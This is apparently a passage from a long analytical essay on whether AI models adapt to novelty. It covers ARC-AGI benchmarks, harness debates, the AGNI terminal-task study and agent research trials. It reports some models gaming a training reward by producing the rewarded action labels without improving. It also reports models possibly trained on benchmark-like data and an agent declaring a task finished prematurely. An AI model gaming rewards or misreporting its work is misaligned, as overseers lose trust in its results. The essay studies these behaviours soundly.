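This is good evidence that o3 sometimes took shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it took far more of them than people do. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the human rules for correct grids, because those rules were missing or unclear. If all of them were shortcuts, the human figure would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the real difference could be well under 20 points. People also saw the grids as pictures, so they had no code numbers to sort. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that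 people might take some of the same shortcuts if they worked from text.

The rule a model states may also differ from what it actually did. The grids matched the stated rules in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, which is reassuring. But when they ran the models three times on some items, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only a little over half of cases. The models seem to use shortcuts on some attempts rather than consistently.

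When the tasks were given as images instead of text, o3's score fell to 29.2%, even with Python, but it stated the intended rule for 40% of the items. It often understood what to do but failed to draw the right grid, which fits Bober-Irizar's suggestion that handling the grids is a separate difficulty. In this setting, the score understated o3's ability to abstract.

The demonstrations often allow more than one rule. A system that works out a strange, unintended rule from three examples and gets the test item right has still solved a new problem, so it has adapted in Chollet's sense. But Claude's rule stops working when the numbers come in a different order, whereas someone who has understood "the middle one" can use it on any row.

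Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested this in a larger study, *ConceptARC at Scale*, by giving models more items for each rule. They wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts and used it to make 1,600 tasks with ten test inputs each. The best model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but it got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks.

If the model had either fully understood each rule or missed it completely, it would have got all ten grids right on 63.5% of tasks. If it had had an independent 63.5% chance of getting each grid right, it would have done so on only about 1%. The actual result lies between these, so the model seems to have had a reliable method for some tasks and, for many others, one that worked only on some inputs. Some failures may also have been mistakes in writing out a grid when the model knew the rule. It did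 best on tasks about the centre of something, at 83%, and worst on counting, at 33%.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models had similar internal representations for tasks that called for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, even when the rules were quite different. So the models had formed some general ideas, though these matched operations better than concepts such as "inside and outside". The study used only models with published weights, so we can't infer from its scores how the strongest commercial models would do.

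## ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize has replaced ARC-AGI-1 twice. ARC-AGI-2, released in early 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. Leading AI systems did very badly on both at first, but by November 2026 the best scored above 95% on both.

### Harder puzzles in the same format

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids and two attempts of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues describe its tasks as more complex, with greater generalization difficulty. Many tasks combine several rules, or apply a rule differently depending on another feature of the grid. The benchmark has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks, and it reuses 400 training tasks from ARC-AGI-1.

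The new tasks are also harder to solve by brute force than those of ARC-AGI-1, at least half of which a simple search could solve. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a system with no neural network that searches for short rules, guided by built-in detectors for basic patterns. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of CPU time per task. A score of about 10% on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore still weak evidence of adaptation, but the later scores are far higher than this kind of search achieves.

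ARC Prize tested the tasks on members of the public with no special expertise. Between two and ten people attempted each task, and the final set includes only tasks that at least two people solved. ARC Prize therefore says that people can solve 100% of the tasks. This is true of people collectively, but a typical person could score much lower, because a task would qualify even if eight of the ten people who tried it failed.

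The o3 model that OpenAI released scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, at $0.81 per task. A company called Poetiq then raised this to 54% without changing the model, by building a better harness, the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. Poetiq's harness ran a "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly proposes a solution, gets feedback on it and revises it. This raised the cost to $31 per task, about 38 times as much.

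The best score on ARC-AGI-2 reached 84.6% in February 2026 and 92.5% in July. ARC Prize's *Results*, its running table of scores, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on 17 November. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 are even closer to the ceiling. Five of the latest models in the table, from three companies, all scored 98.5% on it.

### What the models already knew

In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues argue that familiarity with ARC accounts for some of this progress. ARC Prize gives models the grids as lists of numbers, with instructions that don't mention ARC or any colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, referred in its working to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the colours that ARC uses for 3 and 6 when it displays the puzzles to people.

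The numbers assigned to the colours are arbitrary, so the model is very unlikely to have worked them out from the puzzle. The public tasks had been online since 2019, so the model had almost certainly been trained on ARC material and recognised the format from the look of the lists. Knowing that 3 means green does not help anyone find a puzzle's rule.

Chollet and colleagues worry more broadly that the public and secret tasks are so similar that a model trained on a lot of public material may do well on the secret tasks without having seen any of them. They believe this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they can't tell whether developers intended it. The colour names are good evidence of exposure, but they admit that they can't measure how much it helps.

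The same report says that reasoning models have shown "non-zero fluid intelligence" and can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know. It also says they can reliably take over a kind of task if their training covers the subject well enough and the task gives them some way to check their answers. ARC-AGI-2 probably meets both conditions. A solver can check a guessed rule against the demonstration pairs before submitting anything, which is why refinement loops work so well on it.

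### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 made it possible to test models on a format they had not practised. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes turn-based games in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player chooses an action, sees what changes, and has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents for such environments, explains that the screen is a 64-by-64 grid and that each level recombines the game's mechanics into a harder puzzle.

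In one game, called cd82, one action rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to reproduce a small picture shown in the top left corner. This is easy to understand once explained, but the player starts with only the picture, the container and some unlabelled buttons.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. Like the puzzles, the games are meant to require only core knowledge. People with no instructions and no experience of the games solved all of them.

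Earlier ARC puzzles give every solver the same few examples, while the games in ARC-AGI-3 make players find the evidence themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploring, building a model of how the game works, identifying a goal, and planning how to reach it. The games also count every action, which shows how much experience the player used. Chollet's measure of intelligence requires this figure, and the earlier versions of ARC don't provide it.

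### How the games are scored

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, an article from the benchmark's launch, explains the scoring. For each level that a system completes,

level score = min(1, (h/a)²)

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the system took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. A system that needs fewer actions than the baseline gets no bonus, and a level it never completes scores 0.

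Later levels carry more weight because they require a better understanding of the game. Suppose a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3. A system matches the baseline number of actions on the first level, takes twice as many on the second, and never finishes the third. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0)/6, or 25%.

The score counts only actions that affect the game. A system can reason for any length of time before each move without losing points, so the score, like Chollet's formula, measures how efficiently the system uses experience, not how much computation it uses.

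At launch, the baseline for each game was the second-best of ten first-time players. Someone who took 50% more actions than that player would score 44%, so an ordinary person would not score 100%, even though people can solve every game. ARC Prize has also compared systems with the median tested person, who is easier to beat. A claim that a system has reached "human level" on ARC-AGI-3 can refer to either baseline.

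The squared formula makes the scores hard to interpret in other ways too. A system that finished every level of every game but took three times the baseline number of actions would score only 11%. Near the top of the scale, a modest saving in actions can look like a huge advance, since cutting the number of actions from twice the baseline to the baseline raises the score from 25% to 100%.

A score below 1% is less ambiguous. ARC Prize planned to stop systems at five times the human number of actions, so any system that completed a level would score at least 4% on it. Under that limit, a system averaging 0.5% could have completed at most an eighth of the levels by weight.

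### From under 1% to 100%

The table below gives scores for the semi-private games under two setups. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves from one move to the next. The other setup also preserves its reasoning.

| System | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
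| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The figure for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Standard scores in the last three rows come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, an article on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan. These scores deserve some caution because the article makes at least one error, giving 2024 as the year of the 90 papers submitted to the 2025 competition. But its scores for Argon and GPT-6.2 with reasoning preserved match ARC Prize's table. That table doesn't state which harness was used, so placing Fable 5.2's 97.7% in the right-hand column is an inference.

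The early rows aren't fully comparable with the later ones. ARC Prize gave Opus 4.6 a score of 0.25% at launch and 0.50% in the April revision of its paper. Around the time it tested Opus 4.8, it changed its instructions to the models. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the new wording explicitly invited models to carry information forward from move to move. ARC Prize didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. Some of them might have scored higher with the new instructions, but probably not by enough to change the overall trend, since Opus 4.8 reached only 1.5% and the later models improved by tens of points.

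### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

ARC Prize examined 160 ARC-AGI-3 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, using records of every move in the games and the reasoning the models wrote as they played. It published the runs with its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the findings.

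Most often, the models identified what individual actions did but never combined these facts. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never inferred that copying the picture required lining up the container before pouring. In another game, it found the right way to rotate and place objects at step 23, then pursued the wrong target and tracked a progress bar that didn't exist.

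The models also misidentified new games as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong because something on the screen looked similar, and then wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 interpreted a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, with bricks at the top and a paddle below.

These failures occur at steps that Langley set out for an agent in a changed world. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 had plenty of observations and noticed the important ones, but failed to build a model from them. The confusion with Breakout is a failure to detect that anything is new. Broad training made this mistake possible, since a model that had never heard of Breakout couldn't have made it, although a person who knows Breakout would quickly drop the idea when the ball failed to bounce.

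### What Astra did differently

GPT-6 Astra was much better at this step. According to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing each game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan moves. For the painting game, such a model might consist of one rule for how each action turns the container and another for which cells the paint reaches from each position. A player with rules like these can test a plan in its reasoning without using up any actions.

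Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. With the Standard harness, its score rose with more reasoning, from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the highest setting, while the cost of the whole test fell from about $48,000 to $26,000. The cost fell because Astra needed fewer moves, and each move requires a new call to the model. The cheaper run still cost roughly $475 per game.

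Astra's written reasoning, like the rules that o3 stated for its puzzles, may not fully explain how it chose its moves, and good notes might be as much a result of understanding a game as a cause. But the action counts are hard to explain without some understanding of the games, because a system can't match a good human player on hidden games by pressing buttons at random or following a script for a different game.

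### Which harness measures the model

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses the name "Provider Adapter harness" for the setup that preserves a model's reasoning. With each new request, the adapter sends the model its earlier reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read. When the conversation gets too long, "compaction" condenses the older parts so that the model can still use them.

This arrangement grew out of a complaint by OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC Prize's software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran its own test with reasoning retained and compaction turned on, and reported 38.3%, ahead of Opus 5's 30.2%. It argued that a benchmark always measures both a model and the technical setup around it. There was also a dispute about whether ARC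 Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older kind of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If so, the official comparison was unfair even by ARC Prize's own standards.

Chollet replied that he ruled out any harness that was built to solve the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that any customer can use. Different companies' models may therefore run with different settings, which he thought acceptable as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

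When Astra appeared in September, ARC Prize published both of its scores. Some people took the 99.9% score as a sign that AGI had arrived, but Constantin (2026) attributed it to the software around the model in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

One good reason to prefer the Standard harness is that it treats all models alike, so the setup doesn't explain why one scores higher than another. With the Provider Adapter, some of the score may come from a company's memory engineering, which nobody outside the company can inspect. The Standard harness also tests a useful skill, since a player who can remember only a page of notes has to judge which facts matter.

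Someone learning a new game remembers her reasoning from one move to the next, and she would play much worse if she didn't. The Standard score partly measures how well a model copes with losing its reasoning after each move, a handicap that users don't have to impose. Astra's results by effort level fit this reading. With the Standard harness, more reasoning per move raised its score by 24 points. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium up, apparently because it no longer had to repeat the same reasoning.

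For the question of whether Astra can adapt, the Provider Adapter score is the better evidence. The adapter supplies memory without supplying any knowledge of the games. The claim that the score came from the harness and not the model is also hard to square with GPT-5.6 Sol's result. Sol had its reasoning retained too and scored 38.3%, so most of the difference between that and 99.9% must lie in the models. (OpenAI ran the test of Sol itself, so the comparison is rough.)

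The gap between Astra's two scores may also look larger than it is. A system that finished every level but took 26% more actions than the baseline on each would score 63%. We can't tell from the total how much of the missing 37 points came from extra actions and how much from levels that Astra never finished.

On ARC-AGI-3, Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with the Standard harness but loses by about two points when reasoning is preserved. Which model is better depends on which of these conditions a buyer will use, so it makes sense to publish both scores.

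Results can differ when a harness is built with knowledge of a game. Before launch, ARC Prize and researchers at Duke University tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness. It scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on one they didn't. In the first game, the makers had done much of the adapting, just as ANALOGY's programmer had done the thinking for his program. The 97.1% shows that Opus 4.6 could read that game's screen and send the right commands, so trouble with the format probably wasn't the main reason for its usual score of nearly zero. But the comparison covers only two games, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight.

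The best memory harnesses may fall in between. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the 2026 competition's paper prize for a method that gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code. Their method contains a human idea about how to study a new game, but the idea would work equally well for a game they had never seen.

### Whether the gains carry over

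Even a fair score on hidden games may reflect practice on similar games. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 did not carry over to ARC-AGI-3 for the models below. Most of these models are small or cheap. The scores come from ARC Prize's table for October and November 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
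| Mercury 3 Preview (Inception) | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 57.5% | 0.42% |

Inkling 2 Small scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2, which would have looked like a historic result a year and a half earlier, but it could do almost nothing with the games in ARC-AGI-3. Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and about 50% on ARC-AGI-3 even with the Standard harness.

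One explanation is that developers have had years to train models on ARC-style puzzles, so a high score no longer requires much adaptation. This fits the evidence that Gemini 3 had learned ARC's colours. Another is that the games also require skills such as keeping track of a long series of moves, which small models do badly. Both explanations are probably true to some degree, and the squared scoring exaggerates the contrast. Either way, a model's score on ARC-AGI-2 poorly predicts how well it will play an unfamiliar game.

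The same doubt now applies to high scores on ARC-AGI-3. The 25 public games had been available for about four months when Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and a developer could have built many more like them. Training on such games could usefully reward a model for exploring, planning and discovering rules, and some of what it learned might carry over to other tasks. But the training would also make the hidden games less novel to the model.

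According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, in a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored about 20 times as high as Opus 4.8.

In one Witness game, a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it must have recognised the type of game rather than inferred the rules from playing. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern fits training on data specific to the genre, though the Witness results can't be used to identify what data Anthropic used.

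Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning. The conventional puzzle may not test novelty, because its mechanics are familiar. He has a point, since it is sensible to guess the rules of a common type of game from its appearance, and people do it constantly. Guessing becomes a fault only when the player sticks to the guess after the game has behaved differently, as GPT-5.5 did with the game it took for Breakout.

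The difference in improvement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ARC-AGI-3 squares its efficiency results. A system that completed every level would score 30% if it took about 1.8 times the baseline number of actions, and 6% if it took four times the baseline. Fairly ordinary progress in efficiency can therefore multiply the score by five. If Witness doesn't square its results, the same progress would raise its score less.

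The result on the unfamiliar game is harder to dismiss, because a model that had become better at adapting in general shouldn't have got worse there. But it was only one game, and a single unlucky misreading early on could explain the result. Witness gives a reason to suspect that some of Opus 5's gain was specific to games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't show how much. Its evidence is also about Opus 5, and the much higher scores of Astra and Fable 5.2 may have a different cause.

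In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work and found that none met the institute's standard for an employee. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 evidently doesn't guarantee competence at a job. But failing these work tasks doesn't show that a model can't adapt, because they weren't designed to be novel and a model could fail them for many other reasons.

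### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. The competition's ARC-AGI-2 track uses the private tasks, so it is the best check on whether commercial models' high scores came from leaked tasks.

Four teams passed the grand prize threshold of 85%, which nobody had reached before. Yi-Chia Chen, working with the Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit project in Austria, won with 91.25%. The previous year's winning score was 24.03%. The initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, says that this track had 3,543 teams and that Chen's system used open-source AI.

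Leaked test tasks can't explain these scores. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues had judged that the remaining accuracy gap on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 was mainly an engineering problem, and the competition proved them right within a year. They thought closing the efficiency gap would still take new science.

But the developers had prepared these systems for ARC puzzles, as the 2025 winners had, so the scores are weaker evidence of adaptation than the same scores from a general-purpose model with no previous exposure to ARC.

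Even a small model can score relatively well on ARC-AGI-2. A model with 76 million parameters, only slightly larger than AlexNet, was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. This was well above the previous year's winning score, though that score was measured on a different, private set of tasks.

On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Chen and Fields Model came second, 1.4 points behind, and a team from NVIDIA was nearly 12 points further back. Tufa Labs' score is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% with the Standard harness, but the winners were tested on different games and had built their agents for the benchmark. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers a $700,000 grand prize to the first eligible agent that scores 100%, and nobody has claimed it.

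### ARC-AGI-4

According to Faisal, ARC Prize hopes to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. Case and Danger similarly describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

This would be a larger change than the move from puzzles to games. Adaptation doesn't require invention, so a system could fail ARC-AGI-4 and still be good at adapting. It is also unclear how well ordinary people would do. For the first three versions, ARC Prize could point to tasks that untrained people had solved and AI systems had not. Most people rarely have an original idea, so a low score on ARC-AGI-4 will be hard to interpret until ARC Prize has tested people on the same tasks.

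## Adaptation outside puzzles and games

The makers of ARC-AGI invent a new rule for every task. In ordinary work, novelty more often comes from a change to something familiar, such as an update that makes a program reject a command it used to accept. Singh and colleagues tested how language-model agents that type commands into a computer terminal handle such changes. Research also involves novelty, because nobody knows the answer in advance. In 2026, AI agents failed at two fairly modest research projects, but AI systems also produced machine-checked proofs on some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

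### How to break an assumption

Singh and colleagues call their method Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection (AGNI). It starts with a terminal task that has an automatic grader. GPT-5.5 attempts the task eight times, and the researchers keep the task only if at least one attempt succeeds. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them.

In one task, the agent has to count the lines that contain ERROR, WARNING and INFO in a set of log files. The obvious method is to search the files for these words, which works when they use the usual one byte per letter. The changed version stores the same logs in UTF-16, which uses two bytes per letter, so the search finds nothing. An agent that trusts this result will report that there were no errors, but if it looks at the raw bytes, it can work out the encoding and count correctly.

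The agent gets the same instructions and no warning, and the grader still checks for the same result. Other changes include a second header line in the middle of a data file and a setting that stops Python's package installer from finding any packages.

A random change might leave the usual method working or make the task impossible, so GPT-5.5 also writes a solution for the changed task. AGNI keeps the task only if this solution passes, the original solution fails, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight fresh attempts without being told of the change. GPT-5.5 also checks that every successful attempt dealt with the change and that no attempt tried to cheat the grader. From the tasks that passed, the researchers chose 345 pairs of original and changed tasks, based on three existing collections: Endless Terminals (140 pairs), TB-Lite (118) and Terminal-Bench 2 (87).

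### The adaptation gap

Each pair gives two success rates, and a third comes from running the changed task with instructions that describe the change but don't explain how to handle it. If these rates are P_base, P_novel and P_disc, then

adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

Suppose an agent solves 80% of the original tasks, 50% of the changed ones, and 71% of the changed ones when told about the change. Its adaptation gap is 30 points, its disclosure gain is 21 points, and its recovery fraction is 70%.

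Seven models attempted every task five times. The table gives their results on two of the three collections, starting with the model that did best on the changed Endless Terminals tasks.

| Model | Endless Terminals: original | Changed | Gap | Terminal-Bench 2: original | Changed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 73.8% | 61.4% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 88.8% | 79.7% | 9.1 |
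| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 66.0% | 54.0% | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 75.9% | 46.6% | 29.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 40.0% | 16.6% | 23.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 28.0% | 13.3% | 14.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 21.1% | 6.9% | 14.3 |

On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, a relative drop of a little under a quarter. On Terminal-Bench 2, its success rate fell from 88.8% to 79.7%, a relative drop of about a tenth. The success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an older OpenAI model with published weights, fell from 78.6% to 29.4% on Endless Terminals, a relative drop of more than three fifths.

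The gap can make a weak model look more adaptable than it is, because a model that solves few tasks has few successes to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-OSS-120B lost more than half of its successes and Kimi-2.6 only a sixth, yet their gaps are similar, at 14.7 and 12.4 points.

Scores on the original tasks roughly predicted scores on the changed ones. On Endless Terminals, the same four models did best on both sets, but in a different order. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 by about two points on the original tasks but trailed it by nearly 13 on the changed ones, so a company choosing between them by their original scores would have picked the one that copes worse when something breaks.

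AGNI derived the changes from GPT-5.5's habits, but they affected the other models too. Across all models and collections, at least 90% of attempts at changed tasks used the part of the computer that had changed, and successes that avoided it were rare.

### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

When the instructions described the change, the agents recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models. Records of the agents' actions, which GPT-5.5 labelled step by step, suggest that they often noticed something was wrong even without this description.

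GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong in almost the same share of attempts, 80.6% and 80.0%. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of attempts and successfully revised its method in 77.5%, compared with only 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. The disclosed instructions identify what has changed, so they supply the diagnosis that weaker models often failed to make.

Agents that revised their method after diagnosing the problem succeeded far more often than those that revised it without a diagnosis. Grok-4.20's success rate was 64% with a diagnosis and 20% without one. This difference may be partly because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 41% of attempts, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5.

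A correct observation doesn't always lead to a better plan. In one task, Kimi-2.6 had to restore a lost update to a biography on a website. The computer had been changed so that Git, a program that tracks versions of files, reused an earlier decision to keep the old biography. In two attempts, Kimi-2.6 read the file and recognised that it contained the old text. It retrieved the update in one attempt, but in the other it accepted Git's report that the conflict was resolved and declared the job finished.

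These labels may be unreliable because GPT-5.5 judged its own attempts as well as those of other models. Grok-4.20 ran without extended reasoning, which may have put it at a disadvantage. But this can't fully explain the differences, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without it and had the smallest gap on Endless Terminals.

More reasoning helped some models. When GPT-5.4-mini went from low to high effort on Endless Terminals, its success on changed tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%, and the gap between its success on original and changed tasks shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B gained 13 points on changed tasks, but its gap shrank by only about four because it also improved on the original tasks. Kimi-2.6 did best on changed tasks at medium effort, with 74.7%, and dropped to 70.8% at high effort.

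### Training on changed computers

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with published weights, to see whether training could close the gap. Training on 8,000 ordinary terminal tasks mostly made the model better at tasks in their usual form. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original test tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the changed ones, so the gap grew from 29 to 46 points.

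The researchers then replaced half of the training tasks with changed versions. The success rate on changed test tasks rose to 27.6%, while the rate on the original ones barely fell. A later version, trained on both forms of each task and required to label every action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, succeeded on 37.9% of the changed tasks.

Rewarding the model for its labels worked less well. One scheme rewarded it for trying new fixes after a diagnosis. The share of failures soon followed by an action it labelled as diagnosis or revision rose from 32% to 88%, but its success rate on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The model apparently learned to produce more of the right labels and new attempts without getting better at finding the fault.

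A different training method, ECHO, used only ordinary tasks but also had the model predict what the terminal would display. This raised success to 68.7% on the original tasks and 26.3% on the changed ones. The gap was 42.4 points, compared with 28.6 after the first round of training on changed tasks, even though the two models solved nearly the same share of changed tasks. Someone who wants a working agent would prefer the ECHO model despite its wider gap, because it solves more of the original tasks.

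It is unclear how much of the gain from training on changed tasks reflects a better ability to adapt. The test tasks were new to the model, but the same pipeline made the changes to both the training and test tasks, so the model had already seen similar faults. On TB-Lite, which came from a different source, training on tasks in both forms raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%. The model probably learned a general habit of checking what went wrong and also became familiar with the kinds of things AGNI breaks.

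### What the terminal tasks leave out

The pipeline kept a changed task only if GPT-5.5 could sometimes solve it, which probably makes GPT-5.5 look better than it would on an unfiltered set. But the changes target assumptions that GPT-5.5 itself had made, which may make it look worse.

The average gap also depends on how the researchers chose the tasks. They deliberately included changes that caused small, medium and large drops in performance for other models, and a different mix would have produced a different gap. The comparisons between models are therefore more informative than any single figure for how many points AI agents lose when conditions change.

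The study has no human baseline. A system administrator given no warning would probably also fail some of these tasks, especially within 32 turns, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.5's 74.5% is worse than a person would do. The study also doesn't include the newest models. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, where later models did far better.

GPT-5.5 could do almost nothing in an unfamiliar game, but it could recover from about three quarters of the changes to a computer. It has extensive knowledge of computers, including UTF-16, which was new only as the explanation for this particular failure. The terminal tasks test adaptation directly, but the right explanation is often already part of the model's knowledge.

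### Two unpublished research questions

An agent doing research also has to revise its plans, but without an automatic grader to show when the work is good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the findings or remember them from training. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

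Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two questions, one about the personas of language models and the other about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. It spent up to six days on each question, with $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. It could search the web, delegate work to copies of itself and ask other AI systems for reviews.

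The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but found the data poorly chosen and the conclusions unsupported.

The agents began to struggle when those first ideas failed. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, most after small tests on artificial data. It then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist, and spent the rest of its time supporting that claim. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected its drafts, and it added qualifications in response. Both agents finished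 with more than half of their model budget unspent.

This resembles the behavior of the terminal agents that noticed a fault but kept to their original method. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and it had much the same problems, although it used up its budget in just over two days. They also mention an Epoch AI experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game 30 times. The models could keep notes on what they had learned, but they didn't improve.

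The study tests much more than adaptation. A person could adapt quickly to a failed experiment and still write a paper that reviewers reject, because a good paper also requires knowledge of the field and a sense of what counts as a contribution. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or the ability to abandon an early belief. The study also covers only two projects, which is a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias.

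### Taking away the instructions

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) tests how agents perform when given less help, using 60 research projects from 11 fields. Each project has four versions with the same goal, data and grading. The first version gives the full method and procedure, the second gives only the method, the third requires the agent to choose a method itself, and the fourth adds irrelevant information.

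For example, an agent may have to predict how a physical system will develop. In the first version of the task, it gets the equation that governs the system and a procedure for solving it. In the third, it gets only measurements of the system, so it must find a suitable model and solve it.

| Help given | Average of 18 systems | GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.91 | 71.78 |
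| Method only | 29.10 | 49.57 |
| Goal and data only | 26.62 | 51.60 |
| Goal and data, plus distractions | 26.99 | 50.41 |

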